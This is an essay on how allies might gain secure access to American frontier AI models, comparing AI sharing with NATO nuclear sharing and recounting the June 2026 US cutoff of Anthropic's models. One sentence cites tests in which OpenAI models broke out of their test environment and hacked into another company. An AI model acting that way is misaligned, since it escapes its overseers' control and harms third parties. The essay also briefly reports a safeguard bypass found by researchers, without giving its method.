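Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, proposed a more specific trade in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. AI companies are short of computing power for inference (running a model after training it), so allies would build data centres to meet this demand. In return, the companies would guarantee allies access to frontier models on terms no worse than American commercial customers get. According to a summary of the interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he expects that most countries without their own frontier models will otherwise bear the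 risks of AI and get few of its benefits.

Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine" would extend the bargain to manufacturing, with American companies supplying the models and European manufacturers supplying industrial data and expertise. Governments would encourage joint ventures between the two with subsidies and looser rules on industrial data. Leicht expects the integration to protect both sides, since neither could easily take the other's contribution and leave. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, a sharp critic of Leicht, quotes and summarises the essay in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026).

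The American company would still own the model and presumably control the weights, even if it ran them in a European data centre. The joint ventures would share the income from the model's use. In Caffarra's account, allies do not promise to stay out of frontier development, and the bargain is based on the assumption that they could not succeed at it.

Leicht has also considered the opposite course, in which a coalition of democracies builds its own frontier AI. In a reply to him in *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj points out that the United States could break up such a coalition by making separate deals with its members. The same weakness applies to an idea guywj credits to Judith Dada, in which countries would pool their chokepoints, from Dutch lithography to South Korean memory chips, and bargain together for access to American models.

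### Chips in return for regulation

The proposals closest to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offer AI chips rather than models. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Members would also agree not to use the chips for excessively risky training runs. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a similar plan from 2024, takes its name from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes O'Keefe's plan as combining domestic regulation, wide sharing of AI's benefits, and a joint refusal to supply outsiders.

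These plans would restrict how a country builds frontier models but would not require it to give them up. A member of Belfield's agreement could train a model as large as any American one if it passed the inspections. The NPT, by contrast, banned West Germany from making nuclear weapons, however safely it proposed to make them.

*Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) rejects shared access as the goal and proposes that mid-sized countries pool their chips, energy, talent and data to build their own frontier models. A few countries would start, sharing costs and key decisions, and others would join later. The members would control their models, so no foreign government could cut off their access. The nearest nuclear parallel, again an inference, is the French-German-Italian project of 1957–58, which NATO's sharing arrangements failed to prevent.

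Distributed training, in which data centres in several countries work on the same model, has made pooling more practical. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that it does not give Europe more chips. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models.

### Forms of sharing and their nuclear counterparts

The nuclear counterparts in this table are inferences from NATO's history and do not come from the proposals.

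| Form of AI sharing | What the ally gets | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use of a model on the owner's systems | Protection by weapons under purely American control | The ally uses the model every day, and the owner can stop it almost at once |
| Weights on allied soil under the supplier's control | A model in a local data centre, with locks that the supplier controls | The two-key stockpile | A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place |
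| Joint ownership | A share in the model and its income | The MLF | The fleet needed a joint decision only to fire, whereas partners would use a model constantly |
| Consultation on policy | Information and a chance to object | The NPG | Private companies make many of the decisions, including how to train the model |

Leicht's proposed trade of data centres for access falls between the first two forms. A government that hosted an American company's data centre could cut off the centre's electricity, a veto somewhat like the one two-key allies had over their own launchers, but it could not run the model without the company's cooperation.

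Engineers could build the supplier's control into the chips. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop unless they kept receiving a digitally signed certificate from another party. He also describes chips that would begin a training run only after every partner had approved it, which he likens to distributing a veto. He suggests these features mainly to prevent smuggling and unauthorised training, but a supplier could adapt them to protect weights held abroad. Hatz's review mentions a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons.

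### What supports the comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is general-purpose, developed by companies and hard for outsiders to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, including when it shows that a nuclear arrangement would not work for AI. It can also supply concepts, show which policies are likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

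Cost is one of the better reasons to compare sharing AI with sharing nuclear weapons. Belfield estimated that a frontier training run in 2024 cost $10 million to $100 million, with the price of the hardware spread over its useful life. If trends continued, he expected a run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the cluster to cost about ten times more. Few allies could pay that alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) describes these allies' position as a choice between depending on another country's AI and falling behind without it. Adenauer's government faced a similar choice over nuclear protection, though with less at stake for its economy.

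Both technologies also depend on scarce inputs. The Oxford group estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Belfield compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, with chips in place of uranium as the input that is hard to produce. He finds the chip supply chain even more concentrated. Between 6 and 59 companies make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the AI supply chain.

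This concentration gives some allies leverage that West Germany never had. The American nuclear arsenal did not depend on West German parts, but American AI companies rely on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. It is uncertain how far Europe could use this leverage. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI value chain. The Future Society, a research organisation, questions how much bargaining power new data centres would bring when so much of the technology, from chip design to the models, comes from elsewhere. Withholding Dutch machines would also slow American AI development relative to China's, which most European governments would presumably not want.

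The United States and its allies have common enemies in cyberspace. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, so an American company that lets NATO and European agencies use one can help protect systems that American forces also rely on. The United States already shares secret intelligence with allies, and Belfield suggests building on those partnerships. But Washington kept custody of its warheads despite the interests it shared with its allies, and the fear of theft gives it a similar reason to keep custody of the models' weights.

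### Where the comparison breaks down

The US government owned the American nuclear weapons, so a West German chancellor needed a promise only from the president. Companies own the leading American AI models, so an ally that wants access needs a company to sell it and the US government to permit the sale. The Trump administration now dictates which companies can use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI…*. This makes the two cases more alike, but the companies can still refuse to sell, so an ally now faces two American vetoes. A guarantee from the company, as in Leicht's plan, would give little protection if the government ordered the company to cut off its foreign customers.

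The economic value of frontier AI is a larger problem. West German industry could prosper without a nuclear weapon, but if frontier AI becomes an ordinary input to factories, offices and research, a country that promised not to develop it would give up control over part of its economy. Supporters of sharing can answer that most countries already import essential technology, and that access on the same terms as American firms would provide most of the benefit. That answer is reasonable as long as the supplier keeps to those terms.

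An ally might also want a say in how a company trains its model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point to tests in July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked into another company. They argue that access does not reduce such risks, because safety depends partly on decisions made during training and testing. An ally in a two-key arrangement had less need to help design the warhead, because its main concern was who could fire it.

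Model weights are harder to place abroad than warheads because they can be copied. The United States could take a bomb back from a German base and know that Germany no longer had it. If someone copied a model's weights, the owner might never find out and could not get every copy back. According to Belfield, no leading company in 2024 met even the middle of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. A supplier that takes this risk seriously will prefer hosted access, which gives the ally the least control.

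Some developers publish their models' weights, which has no nuclear equivalent because no country has ever made warheads freely available. These open-weight models give an ally a fallback if its American supplier refuses to serve it, and make a national programme less necessary. But the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that Chinese models dominate open-weight use, so Europe could exchange one dependency for another. That dependency would be on future Chinese releases, since a published model can't be withdrawn remotely from someone who already has a copy.

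The owner of a hosted model can withdraw it much faster than the United States could have removed its troops and warheads from Germany. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of one of its most capable models, ten days after the company had opened it to European organisations. Access returned on 1 July, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw it again. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that Washington acted for domestic reasons and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. If so, an ally cannot protect itself just by staying on good terms with Washington. Reiners (2026) links the cutoff to Europe's growing interest in AI sovereignty in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*. Fear of American withdrawal had similarly encouraged Adenauer's interest in nuclear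 weapons.

AI also has no agreed line like the one the NPT's negotiators drew between a warhead and the aircraft that carries it. Regulators have often used the amount of computation in a training run, and 10²⁶ operations became a common threshold for extra scrutiny. Belfield calls this a proxy for capability and risk, which regulators use because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. He adds that the threshold is supposed to rise over time. A promise not to build a "frontier" model would therefore cover different models each year.

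A pledge limited to a country's own territory would be no easier to define. West Germany's 1954 pledge covered only manufacture on its own territory. With distributed training, a country could do a tenth of the work on a model at home while its partners did the rest. A workable pledge would have to specify whether that counts as building the model.

### Caffarra's charge of dependency

Caffarra thinks that trading industrial data for access would deepen Europe's dependence on American technology. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argues that:

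1. A model that runs deep inside a manufacturer would take in its trade secrets, prices, customer contracts and correspondence.
2. Once the manufacturer had reorganised its work around one model and one supplier's data centres, it could not easily switch.
3. Profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on having somewhere else to go. The supplier could therefore demand better terms later.
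4. Long-term contracts would not prevent this, because they are almost never enforceable as circumstances change.

She compares the proposal to Europe's experience with American search engines, app stores and online marketplaces. European companies expected fair terms because the platforms needed their business, and she thinks they were wrong. She wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and notes that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with American ones.

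Caffarra's point about bargaining power is a good answer to Leicht's expectation that integration would protect both sides equally. A large AI company could survive losing one European manufacturer, but the manufacturer might have to stop production if it lost the model. A government could reduce this imbalance by negotiating for a whole industry, but only if its companies agreed to act together. The Future Society raises a similar concern in a report described in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, warning that model access agreements can arrive as "gifts" and slowly weaken Europe's ability to make its own decisions.

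Her alternative is less certain. New European data centres would not by themselves provide a frontier model, and *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* gives priority to foreign access because it considers a home-grown one too expensive. Open-weight models could serve instead only if they stay close enough to the frontier. In May 2026, *Build AI, Don’t Block Access*, a brief from ICLE, a research centre that opposes strict European sovereignty rules, argued that the gap between frontier systems and the next-best ones was widening. Caffarra and ICLE may both be partly right, because a model good enough to run a factory may still be well behind the best at finding security flaws.

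De Gaulle had a similar objection to relying on American nuclear weapons, because Washington could refuse to use them, but he had a French weapons programme to fall back on. European manufacturers could get some of the same security more cheaply by keeping their data in a form that other models can use and by testing a second supplier before they need one, which would also show their current supplier that they could leave.

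## Allied access to American AI models in 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. This gave allied governments and businesses a real example of losing hosted access.

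### The June directive

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

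Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, justified the export controls only in general terms, writing that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which weaker models could also find, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

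Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad. The company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. It is hard to tell how much this quarrel influenced the order, but either way, allies lost access because of a dispute between an American company and the US government.

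Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. In Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm identifies two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
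- The export regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export if the software stayed where it was. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

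These legal doubts gave allies little practical protection. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Anthropic complied the same day, far sooner than a lawsuit could have been decided.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, later told Congress that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He explained that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no required role in a decision that affected all of them.

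### How access returned

Access came back in stages. On 26 June a letter from Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

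By then, Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the US government earlier pre-release access to powerful models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

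Anthropic made these promises to the US government, not to allied governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but the licence requirement applied to every foreign country, including Britain.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Model and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | Selected organisations in more than 15 countries | Mythos, to scan their own systems for flaws |
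| 9–12 June | Customers worldwide | Fable 5, with strong safeguards |
| 12–26 June | No customers | Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| From 26 June | Approved US organisations | Mythos 5, under an exemption from the licence requirement |
| From 1 July | Customers worldwide | Fable 5, with a stricter safety filter |
| By 10 September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5 |

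Allied customers therefore lost the public model for less than three weeks, but access to the restricted model took much longer. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to its other American and foreign partners. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA had gained access by 10 September. A three-month delay matters in cybersecurity because attackers may meanwhile find the flaws that the model would have revealed. Britain, by contrast, was among the few countries that could evaluate Mythos from the start, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

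### The G7 and "trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still off. Several delegations talked to American officials, mainly Lutnick, about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced models. In Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The difference matters because a scheme for countries could give an allied government some assurance for its whole economy, while a scheme for companies would let Washington choose individual users.

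The White House said only that it had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was committed to dealing with its security concerns. French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks and argued that wider access was in America's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that could be shut off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued more mildly that it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models. In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, as Stargardter (2026) reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

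At a closed lunch with the leaders, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. According to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026), Canada supported the idea, but nothing binding followed.

Nine days after the summit, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in his letter about Mythos 5. Anthropic said the organisations he approved were all American. The phrase had also appeared before the cutoff, in an executive order of 2 June that provided for developers and federal officials to choose trusted partners for early access to new models. The Europeans were therefore asking to join a scheme whose members the US government already helped pick.

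### Pax Silica without a promise

The EU had another chance to ask for a guarantee when it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a supply chain for AI and computer chips among friendly countries. The member states' representatives approved this on 3 June, nine days before the cutoff, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026). The Commission signed on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, and spoke of better coordination "among trusted allies and partners" in its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

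The declaration was not legally binding. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join* reports that the Commission took part on the understanding that a joint statement of August 2025 already guaranteed the EU's access to advanced chips. The Commission planned to ask the United States to confirm this. When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign, his main request was guaranteed access to American chips and AI models. Reiners writes that Viola came home without even an informal assurance.

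France dropped its objection to Pax Silica after receiving informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The EU therefore kept control over ASML's sales but gained no promise about what the United States would sell to Europe.

The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* describes two views of the EU's decision to join. Supporters say that Europe cannot make enough advanced chips by itself and will have more influence over the rules as a member. Critics say that it has tied itself to a system the United States designed and leads. Both sides probably exaggerate, since the declaration is non-binding and gives Europe few obligations and little basis for demanding anything from the United States.

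### The NATO summit in Ankara

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned. Stanciuc reported beforehand that several European allies still wanted access to Mythos. She wrote that the subject would barely appear on the official agenda, and she expected allies to argue about it only informally. By contrast, NATO has had a permanent body for discussing nuclear plans since 1966.

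The allies had a good military reason to ask for access. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber affairs, pointed out that both adversaries and allies could use the new capabilities, so NATO needed to act first. American agencies were already testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage.

Washington could have offered allies more than it did without promising permanent access. In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) argues that the United States cannot credibly promise never to cut allies off, but that it could set clear rules for when it would do so and later put them into law. Such rules could have required the government to give notice, consult allies or show evidence before a shutdown, though they would not have prevented every shutdown. The government seems to have taken none of these steps for allies in June.

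In July, however, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew that if they did not follow the process in the executive order, his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. He expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

### What European governments did next

On 2 December seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative, which will set up a joint research laboratory. The founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). The non-profit lab will use public computing capacity, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens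 lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the planned start in the second quarter of 2027, and lists reducing reliance on American and Chinese suppliers among the aims.

Governments had already announced two larger programmes. In July the Commission offered €10 billion of public money for seven AI "gigafactories", which are data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. It hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). In September, 19 EU countries launched a project worth more than €10 billion to develop AI for European industry (Krempl, 2026, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*).

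| Programme or estimate | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| European Future AI lab | Over €1 billion at first | Research into new kinds of AI |
| AI gigafactories | €10 billion public, €20 billion private hoped for | Seven large data centres |
| Industrial AI project | Over €10 billion | AI for European industry |
| September 2026 strategy's estimate for catching up | About €800 billion over three years | A serious attempt to match the leading models |

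The three programmes total about €41 billion if all the private money arrives. That is roughly 5 per cent of the strategy's estimate of what Europe would need to catch up, and the programmes will spend some of the money over a longer period. The lab's initial budget is about one eight-hundredth of the estimate.

The lab looks less small next to the 2024 cost of a single training run. By Belfield's estimates, €1 billion would have paid for at least ten frontier runs at 2024 costs, but at the prices he expected within a decade it would pay for at most about a tenth of one.

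Computing power is another limit. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026), an AI-written news summary, says the partners would pool 100 million GPU-hours a year. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip, so this would equal about 11,400 chips running continuously. A single gigafactory would have almost nine times as many chips.

The lab may not need to match the largest American training runs, because its founders want it to study new kinds of AI system, such as models of the physical world. If one of these works much better than current methods, a small lab could achieve a lot. The research is a reasonable bet, but it offers little protection against another cutoff, because nobody knows when it will produce a model that European companies can use in place of American ones.

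The gigafactories would be more useful in an emergency. They would reduce Europe's dependence on American data centres, and European companies could run open-weight models on them if an American supplier withdrew its service. But the seven sites would need at least 700,000 advanced chips in total. Europe does not make enough of these chips, so it would still depend on America for them, and Viola had failed to get a promise that America would keep supplying them.

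By October, the EU and Canada were also planning closer cooperation. According to Reiners, they wanted more bargaining power and alternatives to American AI technology. Canada had supported the American-led coalition at the G7 four months earlier, so it seems to have been keeping both options open.

### Were the fears overblown?

Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, thinks Europeans were too worried about an American "kill switch", the power to shut off a service remotely. He calls the June order a "kneejerk response" to a reported security problem and says export controls were the only tool available. He argues that if the White House wanted to pressure its allies, it could find ways that did less damage to America's most profitable companies.

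The events mostly support Reiners on the motive. The order affected American customers as well as foreigners, and the government lifted it without asking European governments for anything in return. But the order also showed that Washington could shut off a model within hours for reasons unrelated to Europe. A hospital or factory that depends on a model would have the same problem whether the cutoff was meant as a threat or happened by accident.

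Access to AI models can end faster than access to some other online services. *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, mentions recent statements suggesting that American cloud services would run for at least six months after someone used a kill switch. That would leave time for diplomacy and for moving data elsewhere, but users of Fable 5 had no such period.

Reiners thinks Washington should respond to the fears by guaranteeing access. He points out that in 2025 the Trump administration relaxed controls on Nvidia chip sales to China because it thought strict limits would only help the Chinese company Huawei. The same reasoning applies to Europe, where unreliable access could push customers towards cheap Chinese open-weight models.

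Reiners also writes that American controls on frontier models had "only tightened" since the G7 summit. This overstates the restrictions on Anthropic's models, since Fable 5 had returned worldwide and ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5. It more accurately describes Washington's growing role in deciding who may use new models first.

### Sovereignty as a trap, or dependence as a danger

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state behind Pax Silica, described Europe's attempt to become more independent as backward and counterproductive in a post about the "digital sovereignty trap", which Reiners summarises. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* reports that he prefers what he calls "innovation sovereignty" and warns that the alternative risks "synchronized mediocrity".

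The sums and the shortage of chips support part of Helberg's argument. If European governments required companies to use weaker local models, those companies could fall behind competitors that used American ones. But Reiners objects that Helberg did not address Europe's reasons for wanting independence. A European company can accept that an American model is better and still worry about losing access to it overnight.

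Others in Europe concluded that dependence itself was unsafe. The columnist Mika Horelli called Washington "a structural threat to European sovereignty" in *The Kill Switch* (2026), written while the models were still switched off and nobody had said when access would return. Daniel Abbou, president of the European AI Forum, demanded a summit on technological sovereignty and said of AI, "Those who do not control it will be controlled by it." His organisation wanted Europe to invest in and adopt European AI, so it had an interest in a strong reaction.

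European officials were more careful. On 15 June Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technological sovereignty, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said during the G7 summit that Europe needed to catch up on technology (Rose, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). European leaders thus wanted both better access to American models and more capacity of their own, which could help them get that access.

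Allies have the strongest reason to avoid depending on American models for power grids, hospitals, banks and government systems, where even a short interruption could do serious harm. The reason is weaker for an ordinary office that could use an older model for three weeks, since Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

### Did the cutoff cause the European projects?

Much of the European programme predated the cutoff. In March, CSIS was already describing EU efforts to rely less on American technology. The Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June (Hullin 2026, *Building Europe's technical sovereignty*). It included a proposed law that would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of sovereignty and security. One of its aims was to prevent any supplier from having a kill switch over sensitive public services, according to the German Marshall Fund's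 *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. Virkkunen used the phrase "kill switch" nine days before Washington shut off Fable.

The gigafactories were not a response to the cutoff either. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, was describing plans for up to five by 12 June. The Commission had raised the number to seven by the end of July, but the increase could have had several causes. In a report on the July funding, McNeil links Europe's sense of urgency to a general fear that others could use foreign technology as a weapon, and mentions Trump's attacks on European technology rules and China's limits on mineral supplies. The industrial project is also unlikely to have started in June, since 19 governments would have struggled to design and agree on it in three months.

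The cutoff could still have affected how much governments spent and how strict they made their rules. Chavez noted in July that the EU was still writing the rules and that its biggest investments were only plans. The cutoff could therefore have strengthened the supporters of European technology, while an American guarantee could have weakened them.

The new lab is the project that the cutoff most plausibly prompted, because its founders announced it almost six months later and wanted to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. But reducing that reliance was already EU policy before June, and the lab's interest in new research methods suggests that the founders also had scientific reasons. The cutoff probably made the lab easier to justify and may have brought it forward.
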